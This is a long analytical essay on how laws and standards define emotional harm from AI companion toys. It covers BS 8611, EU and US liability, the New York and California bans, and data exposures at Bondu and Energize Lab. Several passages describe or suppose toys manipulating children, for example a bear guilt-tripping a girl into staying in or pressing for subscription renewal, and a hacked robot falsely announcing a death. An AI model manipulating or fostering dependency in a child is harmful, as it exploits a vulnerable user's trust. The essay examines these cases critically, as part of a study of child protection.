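The definition of harm sets no minimum severity. Throwing away the girl's plastic dinosaur is likely to compromise her well-being for twenty minutes, so it counts as an ethical harm, as does sending her to bed. The definition therefore comes close to counting any felt distress as harm. The word "likely" may extend it further, to acts that would upset most children even if this child doesn't mind. Read literally, the definition also describes the cause of the damage rather than the damage, which makes a harm hard to distinguish from a hazard. This imprecision would be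 a serious flaw in a criminal law, but it matters little in a design meeting, where people are trying to list everything that might go wrong and can judge afterwards which risks are too small to address.

Winfield and colleagues tried the method on Purrble, a soft toy meant to help children calm down. Its fast heartbeat slows when a child strokes it, and it has no internet connection. One risk they list is that a child who depends on Purrble will become anxious if its batteries die, another child is using it, or it is lost or stolen. This makes a missing toy the designer's concern under BS 8611. Winfield and colleagues suggest a low-battery indicator and limits on how long a child spends with the toy. Neither would help much once the toy was missing, though a child who had spent less time with it might miss it less. They also say Purrble could disrupt relationships at home, for example in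 a foster family, but they leave that risk for a more thorough analysis.

*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to find such hazards. Participants take each of a robot's functions and ask what would happen if it occurred more than the user expects, or earlier, or never. The five researchers tried this themselves on a robot that offers to set up a video call when its user looks lonely. They thought the user might come to prefer the robot to people, which BS 8611 lists as robot addiction. She might also start to believe she was lonely because the robot kept suggesting it, a hazard they did not find in the standard. A designer applying "never" to the talking bear would ask what happens on the first night that it doesn't answer.

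Following BS 8611, Menon and colleagues also hold that perceiving a hazard can be an ethical harm, whether or not any other harm follows. If the girl wrongly thinks that the bear is spying on her for her teacher, her fear counts as an ethical harm.

BSI, the British national standards body, withdrew the 2016 edition of BS 8611 on 27 March 2023 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016) and replaced it. The changes listed in *BS 8611:2023* (2023) are updates to one table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks, along with editorial corrections and renumbering. The definitions aren't on the list, so their substance probably hasn't changed. BSI still describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones and including psychological and social hazards.

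BS 8611 is guidance, so a toymaker can ignore it without penalty. Its definition of harm can be so wide partly because nobody has to pay damages or go to court over a child's distress.

### Liability for psychological damage in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI systems, so it needs a narrower test. Article 6 counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. The preamble adds that the damage should be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health, and potentially require therapy or medical treatment. It names the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases as one guide. This test is close to defining harm as serious or lasting psychological impairment.

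The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to bears that reached the market earlier.

The girl's distress would probably not meet the test if she slept badly for a fortnight and then recovered. If she became so preoccupied with the loss that she couldn't cope at school, a doctor might diagnose an adjustment disorder, which the classification describes as one where failure to adapt to a stressful event causes significant impairment. She wouldn't need to have had therapy already, because the test covers damage that could require it.

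Even with a diagnosis, her family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They wouldn't have to show that the company was careless, because liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. Whether a product is defective depends on whether it is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, not on whether it is fit for use. When a company closes its servers, the bear becomes useless but not obviously unsafe, so even a child who became ill might have no claim.

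A lawyer could still try to argue that a toy sold to five-year-olds as a best friend is unsafe if it can suddenly stop working. An online service that the manufacturer controls counts as part of the product, and a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection can be defective. Courts should also consider how the company presented the product, how long people would expect it to last, and the needs of its intended users. The argument would be bold, because it treats grief as a safety problem.

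The family would have a better case if the bear had terrified the girl until she became ill. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning on the box can't make a defective toy safe, and the toy's normal use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children.

It may be easier to claim for the cloth rabbit than for the bear. Suppose a defect makes the household robot mistake the rabbit for rubbish and destroy it. Destroyed property counts as damage, so the family could claim the rabbit's value, perhaps five euros. If their national law allows it, they could also claim for non-material losses that follow from the damage, such as pain and suffering. The girl's grief could then count without a diagnosis, because it follows from the loss of an object. The family would probably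 spend more on a lawyer than they could win.

Under the directive, a privacy infringement such as secret recording triggers liability only if it leads to a kind of damage that the directive covers. The family might have a claim under data protection law instead. If the bear has no defect and the parents shut it in a cupboard, the directive does not apply, however ill the girl becomes.

### Emotional distress in American courts

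In the United States, claims for emotional distress depend mostly on state law, which varies. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the general rules in its *Restatements of Torts*. There are two main types of claim.

Section 46 of the second *Restatement of Torts* covers deliberate or reckless conduct that is extreme and outrageous and causes severe emotional distress. A comment explains "severe" as distress that no reasonable person could be expected to endure.

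Under section 47 of the third *Restatement*, a person can be liable for negligently causing emotional harm if the harm is serious. The negligence must also have either put the victim in immediate danger of bodily harm or occurred in a kind of activity or relationship where carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. Traditional examples of the second kind are wrongly telling someone that a relative has died and mishandling a relative's body.

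A claim over a child's missing toy would almost always fail both tests. Parents who put an unsafe bear in a cupboard aren't behaving outrageously. A company that runs out of money and switches off its servers has probably treated its customers badly, but its conduct is far from outrageous. When the household robot throws out the rabbit, nobody is in physical danger. A comment on section 47 accepts that losing a pet or an object of sentimental value can be seriously distressing, but it also rules out recovery for emotional harm caused by negligent damage to personal property, so the family could recover the price of the rabbit but nothing for the month of bad nights.

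The answer might change if a company exploited the child's attachment. Conduct can become outrageous because the person responsible knows the victim is unusually vulnerable. If a company had its bears tell small children, "I'm dying because Mummy won't renew the subscription," a court might well find that outrageous, though the family would still have to prove severe distress.

Courts set these limits partly because distress is easy to claim and hard to check, and almost any careless act upsets somebody. Those are good reasons not to let people sue over every disappointment. But the limits also exclude relational harm that the child doesn't feel. If a girl gradually stops confiding in her mother because she has the bear, she has no diagnosis and no severe distress, so she would have no claim on either side of the Atlantic.

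### European rules for toys and AI

Preventive rules can apply before a child becomes ill. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), a new law on toy safety, covers products meant for play by children under 14. Its opening article, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions* reproduces, calls for "due account of the precautionary principle", which allows regulators to act against a serious risk before the science is settled.

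Manufacturers must assess a toy's safety before selling it. According to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*, they should, "where appropriate", make sure that digital toys do not pose risks to children's mental health. This threshold is lower than medically recognised damage, because a risk is enough. It is still higher than the threshold in BS 8611, because a toy that makes a child cry for an evening when it breaks doesn't endanger her mental health in any ordinary sense.

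This rule could cover the loss of a toy if the toy's design made losing it dangerous. A maker might have to consider what happens to a lonely child when the only thing she confides in stops working. It is less clear how the maker would show that the risk is acceptable, since nobody has good figures on how often such a loss causes lasting problems. The words "where appropriate" also let a maker decide that its toy needs no such assessment.

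The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it applies only from 1 August 2030, as Eurofins' *Tech Watch* explains. Until then, toymakers follow the 2009 directive. According to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*, toys that meet the old rules and reach the market before that date can stay on sale afterwards. A girl who is five in December 2026 will be eight or nine when most of the new rules start to apply.

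The EU's AI Act already applies to some of the worst cases. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- The system exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation.
- Its aim or its effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour.
- The distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

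The effect is enough, even if the company didn't intend it. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, with a lower maximum for small companies.

Taking a toy away from a child doesn't break this rule, because removal isn't exploitation, but a toy could break it by exploiting her fear of losing the toy. For example, whenever the girl wants to go out, the bear might tell her that it will be sad and alone, and she might start staying in her room. She is vulnerable because of her age, and the bear has changed her behaviour. Missing one afternoon with her cousin isn't significant harm, but a year of missed afternoons might be, and the Act's preamble says that harms can accumulate over time. An authority would still need evidence that the bear was likely to have this effect, and recordings of its conversations could help provide it.

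### New York bans toys that act as friends

On 24 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on AI chatbot toys. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits anyone from making, exchanging, distributing or selling these toys in the state, or holding them for sale. Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that the ban covers toys marketed to children aged 12 and under. It runs for five years from 22 February 2027, so it does not apply to the 2026 Christmas season.

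The ban doesn't apply to every toy that talks. It covers those with an "AI companion", a term that the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) reserves for systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship. Such a system does this by:

- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, so as to personalise the interaction and keep it going
- asking questions about emotions without being prompted
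- keeping up a continuing dialogue about personal matters

The definition joins the three features with "and", so a toy apparently needs all of them to be covered. The girl's bear would qualify if it remembered her bad day at school and asked the next morning whether she still felt sad. A maker might escape the ban by erasing the bear's memory of her every night, or by stopping it from asking about her feelings. Either change would make the bear less like a friend, which is presumably what the legislators wanted, but the bear could still give her dangerous information, such as where to find the matches.

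The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was injured. The penalties apply to an "operator", someone who operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. The original version of *An Act to amend the general business law*, from March 2026, would have allowed the attorney general to pursue any person or business that broke the ban. Under the amended wording, a shop that sells a banned toy breaks the law, but it is less clear that the shop would have to pay a penalty.

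When Hochul announced the law, she said that chatbot toys could expose children to inappropriate conversations, "manipulate their feelings or put their privacy at risk" (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). In the remarks Hughes quotes from the news conference, she spoke about explicit talk and harmful ideas. The bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, gave emotions more weight. He warned of toys designed to create emotional dependency and of children who miss out on social skills because a toy has replaced people (New York State Senate, 2026, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*).

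The act bans a kind of relationship between a toy and a child because that relationship might be harmful, but it sets no test for emotional harm. A separate New York law, which Hochul signed in October 2026, addresses emotional harm more directly. Hughes reports that it bars companies from offering children certain unsafe chatbot features, including ones that foster emotional dependency.

Scottish Legal News' *And finally… toy story* confirms that owning and using the toys remains legal, so neither the girl nor her parents would break the law by keeping the bear. The act has no provision for winding down the services behind toys that families already own. If a company depends on new sales to pay for its servers, the ban could contribute to the kind of sudden shutdown that ended Moxie.

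### California's SB 867

California passed a similar ban first. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 10 September 2026, and it became Chapter 189 of that year's statutes, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). From 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031, nobody may make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot. The bill had passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate unanimously, according to the California State Senate.

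California's measure covers toys for children under 16, so it includes some that New York's ban leaves out. Its definition of a chatbot is also broader in one respect, because a companion chatbot doesn't have to ask about feelings. It has to give adaptive, human-like replies and be capable of meeting a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. A bear that remembers the girl but never asks whether she is sad might therefore be legal in New York and illegal in California.

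Newsom had been more cautious a year earlier, in October 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reports that he thought its prohibitions were so broad that they might in effect ban children from using conversational bots. SB 867 is an outright ban, but it covers only toys, so a child can still talk to a chatbot on a tablet.

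The two states also enforce their bans differently. SB 867 borrows its civil liability from SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots. TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots* describes this as a limited right for users to sue if they can show injury from a violation. So a California toymaker breaks the law by selling the bear even if it upsets no one, but a family that sues has to show injury, and a child's distress may not be enough.

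### Does a ban protect children or prolong ignorance?

Supporters say these temporary bans, called moratoriums, allow time for research and rule-making. Gounardes wants experts to study the toys before they do more damage. Ted Lempert, president of the advocacy group Children Now, which sponsored SB 867, wants safety standards in place before the toys reach children. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Giella that a pause would let companies and regulators work out what role, if any, AI should play in children's lives.

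The argument is more persuasive for slow, hidden harms than for shocking remarks. If a talking bear weakens a child's closeness to her parents, the effect may take years to show, and she can't get those years back. She loses little by waiting, because she has other toys.

Sameer Hinduja (2026), who studies how young people use technology, replies in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* that a sales ban prolongs the ignorance it is supposed to end. He accepts that researchers know very little about AI toys. But he argues that an afternoon in a laboratory can't show what a year of ordinary use does to a child, and that researchers can't study ordinary use unless families have the toys at home. He expects Californians to know about as much in 2031 as they do now.

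This is a real difficulty, particularly in New York, where the law bans distributing AI toys and makes no exception for research, so nobody could run a randomised trial there. The objection is weaker elsewhere. Researchers can work in the other 48 states or abroad, and can follow children who already own a toy. They might also learn something by comparing states with and without a ban, although children who can't have a talking bear may turn to a tablet instead. Moxie was on sale for about four years without leading to the studies that Hinduja wants, which suggests that leaving toys on the market isn't enough unless somebody also pays for the research.

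Hinduja also argues that public scrutiny works faster than a ban. After PIRG reported that the Kumma bear talked about matches and sex, its maker withdrew it and brought it back without those faults. Giella adds that PIRG found the 2026 version of Miko 3 "much less clingy" than before. But PIRG's tests that year also caught an AI panda giving instructions for lighting a match. Public scrutiny can get faults fixed when a tester can hear them in an afternoon, but it is much less likely to reveal that a child has stopped talking to her father.

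He is right that a ban treats careful and careless companies alike. A toy that deletes its recordings after 90 days and gives parents proper controls is as illegal as one that does neither, so companies have less reason to improve. He also points out that phones and tablets expose far more children to chatbots. In a national survey he conducted with a colleague, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. A toy ban therefore leaves a larger problem untouched, though a survey of teenagers is weak evidence about five-year-olds.

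Hinduja argues that children have always told secrets to stuffed animals and been heartbroken when they lost them, yet nobody proposes to ban teddy bears. This is a good reason not to treat grief over a lost AI toy as proof that the toy was harmful. An AI bear still differs from a cloth rabbit, because it can ask a child to stay and a company can switch it off. Hinduja would regulate what toys say through enforceable standards. Good standards would probably be better than a ban, but the European ones don't start until 2030.

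New York's original bill would have answered much of his objection. It required four state officials, including the commissioner of mental health, to report within four years on whether the toys create emotional attachment and dependency and whether they replace human contact. Gounardes's press release in June still described a study by a task force, but the amended bill gives the state five years without assigning anyone to study the toys.

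### How the rules compare

| Instrument | Emotional harm it counts | Proof it demands | Before or after the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Anything likely to compromise psychological well-being | None; designers judge the risk | Before |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Medically recognised damage to psychological health; other distress only if it follows from damage the directive covers and national law allows it | A defect, the damage and a causal link | After |
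| US tort law, deliberate or reckless conduct | Severe emotional distress | Extreme and outrageous conduct that caused it | After |
| US tort law, negligence | Serious emotional harm | Negligence that caused it, usually with physical danger or a special relationship | After |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | Risks to children's mental health, where appropriate | The manufacturer's own safety assessment | Before, from August 2030 |
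| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Significant harm, including psychological harm | Exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour, and actual or reasonably likely harm | Either |
| New York's ban | No test; it bans toys that simulate a relationship | That the product is a chatbot toy; no proof of injury | Before |
| California's SB 867 | No test; it bans toys with companion chatbots | That the toy includes one; a user who sues must also show injury | Before, with private claims after |

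## How does the answer change the verdict on a toy robot that watches and records?

New York's ban lets the girl's parents keep the bear they already own, so they still have to decide whether to take it away. Taking it would upset her at once, while leaving it in her room would let it keep recording her, which she doesn't know about and may never feel. The definition of harm they choose affects how much her distress and the recording each matter, but they also need to know where the recordings go.

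### What the toys capture and who can listen

Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, is an early example. When a child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the sound over Wi-Fi to the servers of ToyTalk, which analysed speech for Mattel. The Next Web (2015) reported that staff at ToyTalk, and at partner companies ToyTalk wouldn't name, listened to recordings, partly to improve the speech recognition. According to Bioethics Today's *Hello Barbie*, parents signed a consent form in an app and could then get a weekly email with links to their child's conversations, which they could play or delete.

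Other people could sometimes listen without permission. *Hello Barbie Doll Vulnerable to Hackers* (Hackett, 2015) described flaws that let hackers eavesdrop on traffic between the doll's app and the servers. The law firm Spirit Legal's *Is the doll "My Friend Cayla" an illegal eavesdropping device?* explains that Cayla, a rival doll, used Bluetooth to reach a phone or tablet app that connected it to the internet. If the maker of such a doll doesn't secure the Bluetooth link, anyone close enough can listen. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) reports that in 2017 hackers accessed 2 million recordings of children and parents made by CloudPets, another brand of toy.

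Toys with chatbots keep more detailed records. A neighbour asked Thacker, a security researcher, whether the Bondu toys she had ordered for her children were safe (*Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, 2026). A friend of his found a web page that let anyone with a Google account into the company's control panel and read the transcript of every conversation between a child and a toy, along with children's names and birthdays, relatives' names, and the goals parents had set. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) puts the number of logs at more than 50,000. Bondu closed the panel ten minutes after receiving the report, and its records showed no other intruders. But everyone at the company had been able to read the conversations, because the whole team shared the customer support work.

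A larger exposure came to light in October 2026. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, in which the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations with Eiliko companion robots and more than 31,000 profiles of children. The service had used people's conversations to work out their relationships and personality traits, and it kept photographs of children at web addresses that anybody could open. A reporter bought an Eiliko and asked whether it shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

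Hello Barbie sent speech only while a child held the buckle. Some newer toys listen whenever they are on and store what they hear, which is much of why they seem like friends. If the bear asks the girl on Tuesday about the cousin she mentioned on Monday, the system has stored the cousin's name, and a stranger who breaks in can read it. Companies may also share data deliberately. The National reports that the robot maker Miko warns it may share some data with game developers and advertising partners.

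### What recording can do to a child

Fright after a hack is the easiest of these harms to recognise. Azdoufal remotely changed the memory of the reporter's Eiliko, and the robot then said that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. In a later test it gave sexually explicit orders. The reporter was an adult and knew about the experiment. A five-year-old whose own bear told her that her parents were dead might be terrified, and might sleep badly long after they had shown her they were alive. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a home robot that a hacker could also have driven around the house, filming the family and speaking to them.

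The girl could also lose trust in her parents if she learned that they had been listening. For *Toys that Listen* (2017), McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues interviewed parents and children who had played with Hello Barbie and a talking dinosaur. The children often didn't realise that other people might hear what they told the toys. GeekWire (2017) quotes one child's reaction to finding out: "That's pretty scary." One remark can't show how often children lose trust, and age probably makes a large difference. A five-year-old is used to her mother overhearing everything, while a ten-year-old who has told a doll about a crush may feel betrayed. Parents who listen are also likely to reveal it eventually, for example by asking about a quarrel that the child has mentioned only to the doll.

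Telling her about the recording from the start would protect her trust, but it might make her play less freely. She may stop whispering to the bear, or stop making it say rude things about her brother. Most of the lists of what is good for children include play, so this would be a loss even if she didn't mind. The effect might be brief, because a five-year-old may well forget about the microphone within hours. None of these studies compared how children play before and after they learn that a toy records them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

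Finally, strangers may be able to read her conversations without her knowing. Suppose she had owned a Bondu toy. If the company's records are right, the only outsiders who could have seen her transcripts were two researchers, who looked at no more than they needed to prove the flaw existed. She was at risk, as she would be if a lorry narrowly missed her, but a risk that comes to nothing usually leaves a person no worse off. Someone who used the information could harm her. American Scientist mentions that a toy could reveal when a house is empty or when a child is likely to be alone.

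The same recordings can affect people who never agreed to them. ABA Journal's *Moms sue Mattel, saying 'Hello Barbie' doll violates privacy* reports a lawsuit by two mothers who argued that the consent process did not protect playmates whose voices the doll might pick up. If the girl's cousin comes to play, the bear might record him too, though his parents probably haven't read its privacy policy.

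### An imaginary bear and a real toy

Three years before the first American tests of chatbot toys, Winfield and colleagues assessed a bear very much like the girl's. They invented RoboTed, a simplified version of the robot bear in the 2001 film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. It has cameras for eyes and recognises its owner's face. It tells stories, sings, and answers questions by sending speech to a chatbot on the internet. It also has a childminder function that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it from elsewhere. These are the ratings that bear on watching and recording:

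| Hazard | What might happen | Risk | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Consider having the bear announce that it needs to sleep |
| Deception | She believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal the childminder mode and use the parents' own voices |
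| Over-trust by parents | They come to rely on the childminder function | High | Remove the function |
| Weak security | Hackers reach the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Privacy | Someone steals pictures and voice recordings | Medium | Delete personal data at once, in a way others can check |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can find out why the bear harmed a child | High | Keep a secure log inside the bear |

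The childminder function is the only one that Winfield and colleagues suggest removing altogether, because parents might depend on it too much. Removing it would also deal with the child's over-trust. She may tell the bear a secret without realizing that her parents are listening, or she may tell it something she is too embarrassed to say to their faces, hoping they will hear, when nobody is listening. The second mistake could matter more if the secret is that someone is hurting her.

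The advice on logging conflicts with the advice on privacy. A log helps to explain an accident only if it contains what the bear heard and did, but the privacy advice says to delete that personal data. Winfield and colleagues limit the conflict by storing the log inside the bear and keeping only the last few hours. They also rate the theft of recordings as a medium risk. That looks low after the exposures at Bondu and Energize Lab, although researchers rather than thieves found both. The team acknowledges that its method is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust or dependence on a toy.

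The assessment covers the loss of RoboTed only briefly. It mentions under addiction that a child may be distressed if the bear changes or fails, for example if it stops recognising her face. It treats a bear that nobody can repair as an environmental problem, though losing her friend would probably matter more to the child than the waste. It doesn't cover what happens if the company switches off the chatbot.

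Purrble, the soft toy with a heartbeat, is meant to calm children. It makes a useful comparison because it has no camera or network connection and stores no data. Its software is a counter that adds a point when a child strokes its back and subtracts 20 when she turns it upside down. Winfield and colleagues found no privacy or security risks. Yet they rated a child's dependence on it as a medium risk, the same as RoboTed's addiction risk, because she may become anxious if the toy is lost or unavailable.

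Removing the camera and the connection would prevent the harms of surveillance, but losing the toy would still be about as distressing, because the child's attachment doesn't depend on being recorded. A family choosing a toy for the first time can therefore have most of the comfort without the recordings, but the girl's parents can expect her to notice if they replace the bear with a Purrble.

### The verdicts under four definitions

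The next table applies the four definitions of harm to four things the parents or the company might do. The girl is five and talks to the bear every day. "Recording secretly" means that, without her knowledge, the bear stores what she says and her parents sometimes listen. The table compares keeping the bear with not having it from now on, and secret recording with having the same bear but not recording. It compares both ways of removing the bear with keeping it. "Yes" means the act makes her worse off in some respect, even if it is better for her on balance.

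| Is it harmful? | Physical injury only | Any felt distress | Serious or lasting impairment | Setback to interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the bear | No, unless she follows dangerous advice | Yes, now and then | Probably not, but nobody has checked | Yes, if it replaces people or someone misuses her data |
| Recording secretly | No | Not until she finds out | Only if discovery or misuse does severe damage | Yes, if it betrays a trust she relies on |
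| Removing it suddenly | No, unless lost sleep makes her ill | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| Phasing it out | No | Yes, though perhaps less | Very unlikely | Yes, but usually less |

If only physical injury counts, the parents have little to think about. The bear might tell the child where to find the matches, which is a reason to check its safety filters or get rid of it. Recording doesn't injure anyone by itself. Taking the bear away doesn't either, whether in one morning or over a month, unless she loses so much sleep that she becomes ill. Taking it away gradually makes that even less likely.

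Counting any felt distress as harm gives her the least protection from secret recording, which doesn't distress her while it stays secret. The bear occasionally upsets her, when it mishears her or says it will be sad without her, but she enjoys it on most days, and removing it would make her cry tonight. A robot that counted distress as Herbie did would therefore keep the bear, keep recording, and make sure she never found out.

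Even the choice between a sudden and a gradual removal is uncertain on this definition. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing the bear overnight would make her miserable for an hour a day for a week, or seven hours in all. If her parents instead wean her off it over four weeks and she is upset for ten minutes a day, the total is 4 hours 40 minutes, and gradual removal is kinder. If she is upset for 20 minutes a day because they argue over when the bear goes back in the cupboard, the total is 9 hours 20 minutes, and sudden removal is kinder.

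Under the third definition, most of the cells depend on unlikely events. No study has followed children who own AI toys long enough to show whether keeping one causes lasting impairment. A hacker who told the child that her parents were dead might do serious damage, and so might learning at a bad time that her parents had listened to her for a year. Losing the bear probably wouldn't, judging by the Qrobot trial. That trial didn't compare sudden with gradual removal, so the advantage of phasing the bear out is only a reasonable guess. A parent who accepts this definition can remove the bear with a fairly clear conscience, but would have trouble proving that the removal was necessary.

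Under the fourth definition, every row involves some possible harm to the child. Keeping the bear sets back her interests if she talks to it instead of her mother, or if someone uses what she has told it. Secret recording sets back her interests if she relies on confiding in the bear without her parents hearing, or on her parents being honest with her. If the bear is removed suddenly, she loses comfort and perhaps sleep. Phasing it out should harm her less because she has time to get used to another toy at bedtime, but the bear goes on recording for another month. If the danger is an open connection like Eiliko's, a month is too long, and the parents would do better to disconnect the bear tonight and decide later whether to put it in the cupboard.

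Counting emotional harm therefore leads us to condemn a bear that frightens her, makes her feel guilty for leaving, or damages her trust, but it also supports keeping a bear that she loves. This second result could reward bad design. If a child's grief is a reason not to remove a toy, companies can protect their products by making children more attached to them, and the most manipulative toys would be the hardest to justify removing. Common Sense Media describes a similar problem, saying that some toys encourage a bond and then limit free use. The parents must then either pay or explain to their daughter why the bear has stopped talking.

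### Can a bear notice distress without spying on the child?

Counting emotional harm creates another problem, because a robot can't respond to distress it doesn't detect. In the silent bear example, the microphone picks up the girl crying over her lost rabbit. Hello Barbie would have picked up nothing unless she held down its buckle. Toys that listen only when a child activates them protect her privacy better, but they are almost useless for detecting that she is unhappy.

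American Scientist suggests that a toy could alert a parent, guardian or social worker if a child said something that pointed to abuse. It cites a 2016 study by Cindy Bethel and her colleagues, which found that children told a robot about bullying more readily than they told a human interviewer. The study used interviews, though, and a bedroom toy that reported everything it classified as a sign of abuse would raise many false alarms. It would also have to alert the right person, since a message to a parent would do more harm than good if the parent is the abuser.

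How much the robot has to record depends on which kind of distress it is supposed to detect. A designer who counts every upset needs a microphone that is always on, but the robot needs only a few seconds of sound to notice that the girl is wailing and can then discard it. A designer who counts only lasting impairment needs the robot to keep records for much longer, such as a month to notice that she has been sleeping badly all that time. Both designers would still have to deal with programs that often misread children's faces.

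One solution is to process everything on the toy itself. Michigan Public (2025) quotes an executive at Miko, who said that the Miko 3 robot handles all visual data on the device and never sends it to the cloud. The robot also has a shutter that lets parents block the camera. If the on-device processing works as described, it keeps pictures away from the company's staff and from anyone who breaks into its servers. The executive's statement was only about visual data, so it doesn't cover what the microphone picks up.

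Local storage also doesn't stop people in the house from looking at what the robot records. Davis (2026), in *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, tested a $700 bear-like robot with a camera in its nose and AI that runs on the device. The app let Davis see the robot's photo album, which was full of close-ups of Davis's child. It also produced a diary of what happened to the robot each day, which the child liked. A twelve-year-old might mind a parent seeing these, even if the pictures never left the house, though a five-year-old probably wouldn't.

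In principle, a bear that runs entirely on its own hardware could also keep working after the company that made it closes, which would have helped Moxie's owners a lot. But the company can still lock the toy's features. Davis called the Kata Friends "totally useless without a subscription," although its basic behaviour needs no internet connection, and listed "It made my kid cry" among its faults. Parents don't seem especially reassured by local storage either. In Common Sense Media's poll, 42% wanted AI toys to save no data, while 19% would accept saved data only if it stayed on the device.

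The other common suggestion is a visible signal. According to Privacy International's *Toys that Listen*, McReynolds and colleagues recommended that toys show clearly when they are recording, and that designers reconsider whether they need to store conversations at all. Hello Barbie already had a light for this, yet children who played with it were often unaware that anyone else might hear them. A child can learn from a light that the doll is doing something, but not that a person in an office may play the recording next week. A five-year-old would understand much more easily if the parents in the RoboTed case spoke in their own voices, but parents who want to eavesdrop will keep quiet.

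The two measures work better together, and with a more modest aim. The bear could listen for a loud cry, process the sound on the device, store nothing, and ask "Shall we find Mummy?" The girl would know that it had heard her, and she could say no. Winfield and colleagues advise against having RoboTed ask "Why are you sad?", because that suggests it has feelings for the child, and "Shall we find Mummy?" avoids this problem. Such a bear would miss a child who goes quiet when she is unhappy, and it would never notice a bad month, so her parents would have to notice these things themselves, as they would with a toy that doesn't listen.

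### Is secret recording wrong even if it harms nobody?

Suppose the bear records the girl for a month, and the company deletes the recordings before anyone plays or steals them. She never finds out, and her life goes as it would have otherwise. Many people would still say the company had wronged her, just as a guest wrongs a host by secretly reading her diary.

German law takes a similar approach to hidden microphones. On 17 February 2017 the telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced that it had banned the Cayla doll as a concealed surveillance device. Section 90 of the Telecommunications Act applied to objects that pass for something else or are disguised as everyday objects, and are therefore particularly suitable for secretly capturing people's private words or images. Under that test, the regulator didn't have to show that a child was upset or that anyone had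 listened. The law firm CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?* explains that the section prohibited possessing such a device as well as making, importing or distributing it.

Nine months later the Bundesnetzagentur (2017) banned children's watches that let parents listen through an app without anyone noticing. It had found that some parents were using the watches to eavesdrop on teachers during lessons. These parents presumably meant well, and the teachers may never have known, but the teachers still had a complaint because they hadn't agreed to be listened to.

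The ban is limited evidence that an act can be wrong without causing harm. A law can forbid something because it is likely to cause harm, without requiring proof of harm in each case, as drunk-driving laws do. The regulator's announcement gave reasons of this kind, including the risks that strangers nearby might listen in and that a company might use the doll to advertise to the child. The ban shows that a legal rule can work without measuring harm, but someone who thinks only harm matters could still support it as a precaution.

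Such a person could also reply that the girl has an interest in privacy, and that the recording set it back even though she felt nothing. Feinberg says something similar about a libel that the victim never hears of. This reply lets them count the recording as a harm, but it explains little. If we ask how the month of recording harmed her, the only answer is that someone recorded her without permission, which is the wrong we were trying to explain. It seems clearer to say that the company did something to her that it wasn't entitled to do, whatever the consequences.

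A five-year-old can have such a claim against a company even if her parents did not wrong her by listening through a baby monitor for two years. Parents of very young children need to know what is going on and usually have the child's safety in mind, but companies are in a different position. University of Washington's *Kids, parents alike worried about privacy with internet-connected toys* (2017) quotes McReynolds as observing that these toys are entering the home, which the law has traditionally protected very well. The child's claim against her parents also grows as she gets older, so listening that was acceptable when she was two may be a betrayal by the time she is twelve.

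Consent helps separate these cases, though it doesn't settle all of them. American Scientist points out that children can't give informed consent, so their parents decide for them. If the parents understand what the bear records and agree to it for a good reason, the company is much less to blame. Thacker thinks Bondu's privacy policy disclosed what the company collected, but doubts most people read it. A disclosure that hardly anyone reads is more likely to make the recording legal than honest. The girl's parents also can't consent for her cousin.

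A rule based only on harm misses all of this, and on some definitions of harm it encourages concealment. If the harm is the distress of finding out, a toymaker can prevent it by hiding the microphone better. A separate rule against secret recording would require the maker to make the recording obvious or stop. That rule is also far easier to follow, because an engineer can check whether a bear secretly stores sound, but nobody can reliably predict how upset a child would be to find out.

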